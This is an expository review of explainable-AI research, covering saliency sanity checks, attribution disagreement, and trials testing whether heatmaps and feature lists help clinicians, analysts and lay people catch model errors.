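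*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images used. If an image contains a single object, most methods highlight it whatever the weights are. The researchers built images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained models to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images, because its heatmaps marked the object that determined the label. A failure in the 2018 test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

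Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier designed to be easier to interpret. The paper found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomising the model's weights, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights in some way. They may still be wrong about which regions mattered.

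### Does the heatmap mark the disease?

A different check compares heatmaps with what experts see. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study that Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and others published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. They tested seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays showing ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same X-rays to show how closely radiologists agree.

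Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and 76% worse for lung lesions. The point it highlighted most strongly also fell inside the reference outline less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For two of the ten findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did.

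A heatmap can miss the outline because the method is inaccurate or because the model used something else in the image. For example, the model was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers (0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but the hottest point lay on the device only about 36% of the time. The heatmap may have been wrong, or the model may have learned to recognise devices from their surroundings. The comparison measures how plausible a heatmap is to a radiologist, so a heatmap that faithfully shows a model relying on a shortcut should score badly.

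Ratings by clinicians have the same weakness. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier of that name, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. They judged that 95 at least partly matched the region where they expected the abnormality. All 100 came from X-rays the model had classified correctly, so the ratings don't measure whether a heatmap would alert a doctor to a wrong prediction.

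### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods may give different rankings for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

Attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient's creatinine is high and 0 if it isn't, and doesn't use urea. Half of all patients have high creatinine, and exactly the same patients have high urea. For one of these patients, the output is 0.5 above average. One version of SHAP fills in an unknown value at random from past patients, regardless of the known values, so it gives creatinine 0.5 and urea 0. Another version fills in only values that fit the known ones. High urea then implies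 high creatinine, so each measurement gets 0.25.

Both calculations are correct Shapley values. If the inputs were income and ethnicity, the choice of calculation would determine whether the reasons for a refusal included a characteristic the bank's model never used. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should also state such choices, including the reference and how missing inputs were treated.

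Methods could agree and still be wrong, since they could share a fault. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) instead uses artificial data generated from known formulas, which make it possible to calculate how much each input should matter. Each dataset had 20 inputs, 14 or 15 of them pure noise. The table gives the average rank correlation with the correct scores, followed by the share of the total score that went to noise.

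| Method | Linear formula | Nonlinear formula | Formula with interacting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64, 16% | 0.51, 41% | 0.47, 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56, 25% | 0.40, 45% | 0.43, 53% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17% | 0.36, 62% | 0.23, 63% |
| Katakam's own method | 0.71, 7% | 0.52, 24% | 0.53, 40% |

The scores get worse as the formulas become less linear, which fits the linear exception to the theorem. But Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, was promoting his own method, and he took his correct scores from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. The networks for the two harder formulas fitted their training data perfectly but got about 15% of new cases wrong, so they had probably learned some of the noise. A score for a noise input might therefore accurately reflect a flawed model. On two real datasets, about incomes and credit card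 defaults, the methods ranked features overall almost equally well.

### Finding shortcuts that someone already suspects

Developers have nevertheless used attributions to find real faults. In a well-known early demonstration, LIME showed that a model identified wolves by the snow behind them. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays and concluded that they had learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. These cases show that an attribution can be useful to a developer who has an idea of what might be wrong and can follow it up.

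In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much that prior idea matters. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut to one class of training images. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

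When the researchers looked at tagged X-rays, the heatmaps highlighted the tag. Heatmaps for the hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale from 0 to 1 where scores above 0.75 count as high. But heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is a reason to investigate, not proof of a shortcut. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. Faults of that kind occur in medicine. For example, one hip fracture model relied on the type of scanner.

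A developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut might look only at X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of such X-rays from the shortcut model and a normal one, and concluded that the methods did not reveal the fault. Their numbers are less clear, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand X-rays, which counts as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. But in practice a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and an untagged X-ray has no tag for the heatmap to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts and argues that some may, though a person would still have to notice the measured difference.

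Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those not warned about shortcuts, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, the median was still 3 with heatmaps, and only TCAV brought it down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as the tag.

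The researchers checked that their models really were faulty by editing images, without using heatmaps. They added the tag to images that the model had placed in another class and counted how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. They called a model faulty if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time. Any developer who suspects that a model relies on a visible marker can run the same check. A doctor reading a patient's X-ray usually can't edit the image and rerun the model, so the developer or the hospital has to run the check before the model goes into use.

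## How to test whether users catch a model's mistakes

An attribution can pass every check a developer makes and still not help its reader. A heatmap may faithfully show that a model relied on a hospital tag, but a busy doctor may ignore it, or take any coloured region as a sign that the model analysed the X-ray properly. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to show people a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without the explanation, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject.

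### Setting up the trial

The trial should use the decision the explanation is meant to support and the people who normally make it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) recommends using a real task, real data and real users, isolating the effect of the explanation, and measuring success as the organisation would. For a pneumonia model, emergency doctors would decide on treatment from their own hospital's X-rays, and a missed pneumonia would count for more than an unnecessary second look.

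Researchers can then estimate whether there is room for an explanation to improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) compares two ideal decision-makers. The first sees all the information about each case and knows exactly how it relates to the outcome. The second knows only how common each outcome is, so it makes the same choice every time. The gap between their average scores is the most that any use of the case information could add. In an example based on hospital records and chest X-rays, a biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scored 0.5. The gap was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the second decision-maker's score. If doctors already achieve most of that gain unaided, an explanation can add little.

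Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation doesn't help an ideal decision-maker, who has both the case and the prediction and uses them perfectly. The software calculates the explanation from those two, so it adds no information. An explanation can help real people only by helping them use the case and the prediction better, and it takes a trial to show whether it does.

The trial needs at least three arms, with users or cases assigned to them at random:

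- no AI
- the prediction alone
- the prediction with an explanation

A study that compares explained predictions with no AI cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues find this flaw in a well-known study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists used recorded operations to judge the risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with explained predictions than without AI, but nobody tested them with the predictions alone. If the model produces a confidence score, the group that sees predictions without explanations should see the score too, because it is an alternative to an explanation that is easy to provide.

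A user who gives the same answer as the model may have followed it or may have reached that answer independently. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking for an answer before showing the prediction. For numerical estimates, they often calculate the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

where u₁ is the user's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the user's final estimate. A value of 1 means the user moved all the way to the prediction, and 0 means the user didn't move. However, asking for a first answer makes people look at the case more carefully, so it may change the behaviour that the researchers want to measure.

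A trial also needs enough wrong predictions. By the usual formula, researchers need about 93 decisions on wrong predictions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share that users follow. That takes about 465 cases per arm if the model is right 80% of the time, and about 1,860 if it is right 95% of the time. The numbers are higher if a few people make many of the decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Researchers can use fewer cases by adding wrong predictions, but users then work with an unusually inaccurate model and may become more suspicious of it than they would be in practice.

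Researchers should report separately how often users followed correct predictions and how often they followed wrong ones. They should also record how long each decision took and how confident the user was in it. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged may still slow users down or make them more confident in decisions that are no better.

### A worked example

Suppose users judge 100 yes-or-no cases with a model that gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, they follow 85% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 93% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. Since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the correct answer.

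| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed, of 80 | 68 | 74.4 |
| Wrong predictions rejected, of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 80.4 |

With explanations, users' accuracy rose from 78% to 80.4%, but they caught only 6 of the model's 20 errors, down from 10. Reporting only total accuracy would hide this drop and make the explanations look like a success. Under-reliance fell from 15% to 7% of correct predictions, while over-reliance rose from 50% to 70% of wrong ones. The model alone would have scored 80%, so users with explanations added only 0.4 percentage points.

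The gain depends on how accurate the model is. Write p for the model's accuracy, r for the share of right predictions that users follow and w for the share of wrong predictions they follow. The users' accuracy is then

$$A=p\,r+(1-p)(1-w)$$

Explanations raise r by 0.08 and w by 0.20, so they improve accuracy only if

$$0.08\,p>0.20\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{0.20}{0.28}\approx 0.71$$

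When the model's accuracy is below about 71%, the same explanations make users less accurate. With a model that is right 60% of the time, users would be right 71% of the time without explanations and 67.8% with them. This assumes that they follow right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, although people who see more errors may become more careful. The model's accuracy could fall below this threshold at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the trial, and the hospital might not know.

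The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. At 80% accuracy, the explanations lead users to accept 6.4 more correct predictions and 4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong prediction is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the explanations do more harm than good even though accuracy rises.

### Why easier tests mislead

Trials like this are expensive, so most researchers measure something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels:

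- **Application-grounded** evaluations test experts on the real task.
- **Human-grounded** evaluations test people, often without expertise, on a simplified task.
- **Functionally grounded** evaluations use no people and score the explanation by calculation, for instance on how faithful it is.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail. It excluded 84 because they had no evaluation with users and 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task. According to the review, most evaluations in the field measure understanding, trust and performance. Of these, only performance shows directly whether decisions improved.

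Stated trust is a poor substitute because more trust isn't always better. In the worked example, users who follow 70% of wrong predictions might well report more trust than those who follow 50%. Satisfaction has a similar problem, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people who had judged beer reviews with an AI's help whether that help had been useful. Of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, 57% agreed that it had. The figure was 70% among those who also saw explanations, which were phrases from the review picked out by one of the researchers. The two groups' decisions were about equally accurate.

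Many researchers instead ask people to guess what the model will output, a task called forward simulation. But a doctor who knows that the model will call a scan healthy still has to find out whether the patient is healthy. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's success at guessing an AI's output nor their own ratings predicted how well explanations helped with the actual decision. Bansal and colleagues cite the same work as showing that people may prefer one explanation but decide better with another.

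### Does a more faithful explanation help people understand?

Functionally grounded evaluation assumes that people understand a model better when the explanation is more faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw wavy lines and guessed whether an AI would put them in class A or class B. The answer depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The line also had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap explanation to find the right stretch.

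Baer and colleagues simulated the AI, so they knew exactly which stretch mattered and could make the heatmap wrong by a chosen amount. The highlighted area overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then guessed on 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct guesses (chance is 50%) | Participants who named the real pattern |
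|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants were clearly less accurate at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and the difference between 70% and 55% was not meaningful. Faithfulness mattered, but not every improvement in a faithfulness score would have helped participants. Many stayed near chance even with a perfect heatmap. Of the 23 who had a perfect heatmap and guessed at least 80% correctly, only 12 could describe the pattern the AI used.

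Participants' ratings of their own understanding were unreliable. With 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group performed barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, and only when the heatmap was fully correct, so they were least informative for participants who saw misleading explanations.

This experiment used forward simulation, so it cannot show whether faithful heatmaps improve decisions. The simulated AI was also never wrong. The experiment had no arm without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the poor ones were useless or misled people.

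### House prices with a readable model

A readable model has no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a model helps people catch mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. In the main design, the model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either all the weights or only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prices for almost all of them.

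The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The others guessed what their model would predict for each of twelve apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predicted price followed theirs, although everyone would have done better by copying the model.

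The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced it much too high. People who could see the weights, and therefore the cause of the error, corrected the price *less* than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that looking at it first without the model had prevented this. They tested this on another 800 people by showing half of them a message, partly in red, that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the message corrected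 the model more, and visible weights made no significant difference to them, though they again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message.

The finding depends mainly on two invented apartments, and the participants were lay people paid a fixed fee regardless of performance. But it was not caused by a bad explanation method, because the weights participants saw were the model itself. It is another reason to distrust forward simulation, since the people who best predicted the model's output were not the best at correcting it.

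### Teams that could beat the model

Bansal and colleagues noticed a problem with earlier studies that had found explanations helpful: the models were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people given the model's answers and explanations were right 74.6% of the time, and the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the gap is that large, anything that persuades people to agree with the model, even an empty explanation, will raise their accuracy.

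Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each arm after screening. They paid participants for correct answers and, in the review tasks, told them after each answer whether it was right.

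Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, explanations highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments. Some participants saw an explanation for only the model's top answer, and others also saw one for its second-ranked answer. In an adaptive version, the second explanation appeared only when the model's confidence was low.

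On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted words supporting that answer. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the model alone, but no explanation did significantly better than showing just the model's answer and confidence.

As in the worked example, the unchanged totals combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy on the model's errors by about 5%. Most people had found those errors easy to spot, which may have made them wary of the model. The adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the model when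 its confidence was low, but didn't significantly raise their accuracy, perhaps because people who doubted the model still had to work out the right answer themselves.

These results come from hundreds of people, but the model made only eight errors in each set of reviews and seven on the logic questions. Other errors might have been easier or harder to catch, as the book reviews suggest.

### Fraud analysts doing their usual job

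Both of those studies recruited and paid lay people online. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on transactions from a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk transactions and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review the rest. In the experiment, the analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

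*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) had earlier tested the same analysts on the same task, but it raised the share of fraud to 50% and measured accuracy. Its results suggested that the model's score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and that explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15% and measured lost revenue. With their settings, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, while blocking a genuine one costs $80, after allowing for the chance that the customer pays another way or never returns.

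The experiment had seven arms with 500 transactions each. Two were placebos whose "explanations" listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
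| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate but didn't significantly reduce the revenue lost. Adding an explanation brought no significant improvement, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The real explanations did no better than the placebos. Accuracy can be misleading when errors have different costs. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy and also the highest loss, though neither figure differed significantly from the score-only arm.

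The analysts were nevertheless more confident with LIME: they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. They didn't pass significantly fewer cases to senior colleagues, so the extra confidence doesn't seem to have changed what they did. They also recognised the placebos as poor information, but seeing them didn't make their decisions worse.

Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and the results are consistent with explanations causing real harm or having no effect. At a fraud rate of 15%, each arm contained only about 75 frauds. The share of frauds the analysts caught was about ten percentage points lower with explanations than with the score alone, but a sample this small would usually fail to detect a real drop of that size. The analysts also worked through the stages in a fixed order, starting with the data alone, so practice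 may explain some of the gain in speed. All the transactions had intermediate scores, which gave the analysts no clear yes-or-no prediction to accept or reject, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

### Feedback and the wider evidence

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse, and explanations made no clear difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025) to check whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Without such feedback, people have little chance of finding out when a model is unreliable. Only 10 of the 74 studies had an arm with feedback.

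Berger and colleagues measured results in standard deviations, where a negative value means that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the estimate was -0.31 (95% interval -0.48 to -0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30 (95% interval -0.18 to 0.48), so the true value could be zero or negative. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

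These figures use whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, as the baseline, so they don't measure what an explanation adds to a prediction. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and the estimate without it from 148. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback on every review, and explanations still made people worse at catching the model's errors on the beer reviews.

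If feedback turns out to make explanations useful, it will be hard to supply in practice. An emergency doctor may never hear what happened to a patient after admission, and a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. A trial that reveals the right answer after every case could therefore make an explanation look more useful than it would be at work, so the feedback in a trial should match what users will receive.

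## What studies of heatmaps and feature lists found with clinicians

Most participants in the trials described so far were lay people, who may not have known enough to recognise a bad reason for a prediction. Clinicians might do better, because a doctor who sees a high pneumonia score and a heatmap highlighting the patient's collarbones can be suspicious without understanding neural networks. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

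### A trial with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would catch a biased model if heatmaps showed them what the model was using. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states took part online. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they separately judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure, since there could be more than one cause.

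Each clinician assessed nine patients. They assessed the first two without AI, which measured how accurate they were on their own. For the next six, they saw a model's scores for the three diseases. The scores came from a standard model for three of these patients and from models the researchers had biased on purpose for the other three. The last patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

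Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were correct (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, scores and heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | -11.3 | -15.5 to -7.2 |
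| Biased model, scores and heatmaps | -9.1 | -13.2 to -4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from -2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made no difference or even done slight harm. They did not undo the damage, since the whole interval for biased scores with heatmaps lies below the baseline. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that commonly used image-based explanations did not reduce the harm from biased models. With the standard model, the 1.5-point advantage of heatmaps is also small compared with the width of the intervals, so it is weak evidence that they helped.

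A loss of 11.3 points means about one extra wrong judgement for every three patients. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

The figures also give a rough idea of how much bias would cancel the benefit of the model. Suppose a share q of patients receive biased scores and the rest receive standard ones. Without heatmaps, the gain and the loss balance when

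$$2.9(1-q)=11.3\,q,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q=\frac{2.9}{14.2}\approx 0.20$$

With heatmaps, the same calculation gives 4.4/13.5, or about 0.33. Clinicians would therefore be better off with no AI once more than about one patient in five received biased scores without heatmaps, or one in three with them. This gap may not be real, because it depends on two differences that could both be due to chance.

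### Could clinicians see the bias in the heatmaps?

One biased model gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In the example the university published, the heatmap highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

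This heatmap was at least broadly faithful, because it marked the bones the model was using. The failure therefore came when clinicians had to read the heatmap and act on it. They only had to notice that the coloured areas had nothing to do with pneumonia and go back to their own judgement, even if they did not work out that the model was using age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the explanations obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

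However, a heatmap doesn't show why an area is coloured, so the clinician has to guess. Colour over the spine could mean that the model is using the patient's age or position, or that the heatmap is inaccurate. A clinician who has seen heatmaps miss tubes and pacemakers that the model detected correctly has some reason to ignore an odd one. A sentence saying that the model gives high pneumonia scores to people over 80 would have been easier to use, but the trial didn't test one.

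The trial favoured heatmaps in one respect, because the models relied entirely on the wrong areas. A model that relied partly on age and partly on the lungs would produce a less suspicious heatmap. But the trial was conducted as an online survey, and the participants were younger than average for their profession (median age 34) and were not image specialists. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better.

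### Feature lists and the choice of an antidepressant

A list of features avoids some of this guesswork because it names what the model used. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested such lists with clinicians choosing antidepressants, which doctors often select by trial and error. They recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists, and gave each 17 hypothetical cases in random order. Five cases had no recommendation, eight had a good one and four had a bad one. A bad recommendation might be venlafaxine for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

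The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and labelled each one as the output of a different model, so participants could not form an opinion of any one model's accuracy. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Each participant received the score of the drug they chose.

Some recommendations came with a list of four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. Others came with prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. The placebo was a sentence stating only that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The average score without any recommendation was 0.357.

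| Explanation | Average score with a good recommendation | Average score with a bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the recommendation was good, no type of explanation made a significant difference. When it was bad, clinicians with feature lists scored significantly lower than they did with no recommendation at all, but this comparison combines the effect of the list with the effect of the bad recommendation. The fairer comparison is with a bad recommendation that had no explanation, and there the drop was only 0.036 and not significant. The experiment shows that feature lists failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but not that they made the advice more harmful.

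The clinicians also made poor use of the good recommendations. Always taking the model's first choice would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with the model's help, about the same as without it. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar with it at all. An explanation that only made people more suspicious would not have helped these experts much.

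### False explanations

The placebo in the antidepressant experiment contained nothing that a clinician could check. A more demanding test is to give clinicians false reasons and see whether they notice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) reports such a test of a model that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, clinicians chose a dose on their own, then again after seeing the model's dose, and a third time after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had made the explanations false by shuffling the patient's features and their contribution scores. Experts checked that the resulting combinations could not be true of even a rare patient, and nobody told the clinicians that anything was wrong.

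If clinicians gained as much from the shuffled explanations as from real ones, the gain could not be due to what the explanations contained. The placebos given to fraud analysts served the same purpose. But ten cases can reveal only a large difference. The researchers' measure of benefit also combined dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence, which can rise even if the doses get no better. The test also reverses the problem in the trial of biased models, where clinicians had to use a faithful explanation to detect a bad prediction. A clinician who is good at spotting nonsense in an explanation could still miss a wrong dose that comes with a sensible-looking list of reasons.

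### Experiments with marked X-rays

The best results for explanations come from an experiment in which the advice was always correct. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) analysed diagnoses by 222 physicians, who were radiologists or doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. The advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a radiologist, and some X-rays had marks showing where the problem was. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one patient was healthy and a technical fault removed the marks from another X-ray.

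The marks improved the accuracy of the internal medicine and emergency doctors by 5.7% on average (p = 0.042). The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). This fits the idea that people with less training gain more, but the difference between the two groups is small and uncertain. On the hardest case, even the radiologists seemed to benefit substantially.

All the advice in the experiment was correct, so it can't show whether the marks helped doctors see the disease for themselves or only made the advice look more convincing. Only the first effect would help doctors when the model was wrong.

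In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians (132 of them radiologists) diagnosed eight chest X-rays online with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant regions, and others saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good AI system.

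When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes spent less time on the advice and were quicker to adopt it whether it was right or wrong. The boxes therefore seem to have reduced under-reliance, but they may also have increased over-reliance.

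The simulated AI also displayed a confidence level, which the researchers chose at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, the internal and emergency doctors did better with boxes than with examples only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did better with boxes only if it was low. The researchers suggest that high confidence particularly swayed the non-specialists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of typical examples shown with low confidence. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether adding boxes or examples was better than giving the advice alone.

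### Clinicians respond differently to the same explanation

An explanation can help some clinicians and hinder others, which an average can hide. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians judged 65 images in each of three stages, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used images and heatmaps to show which parts of earlier scans resembled parts of the new one. For example, a clinician could see that the model had estimated 30 weeks because the foetus looked like others at 30 weeks.

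On average, the clinicians' estimates were wrong by 23.5 days in the first stage, 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and 14.3 days with explanations as well. The improvement from the model's estimates was statistically significant, but the further improvement from explanations was not (p = 0.6). The same ten clinicians took part in every stage, but the researchers compared the stages as though the participants were different, which makes a small change harder to detect. The model alone was wrong by 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better to rely on it more.

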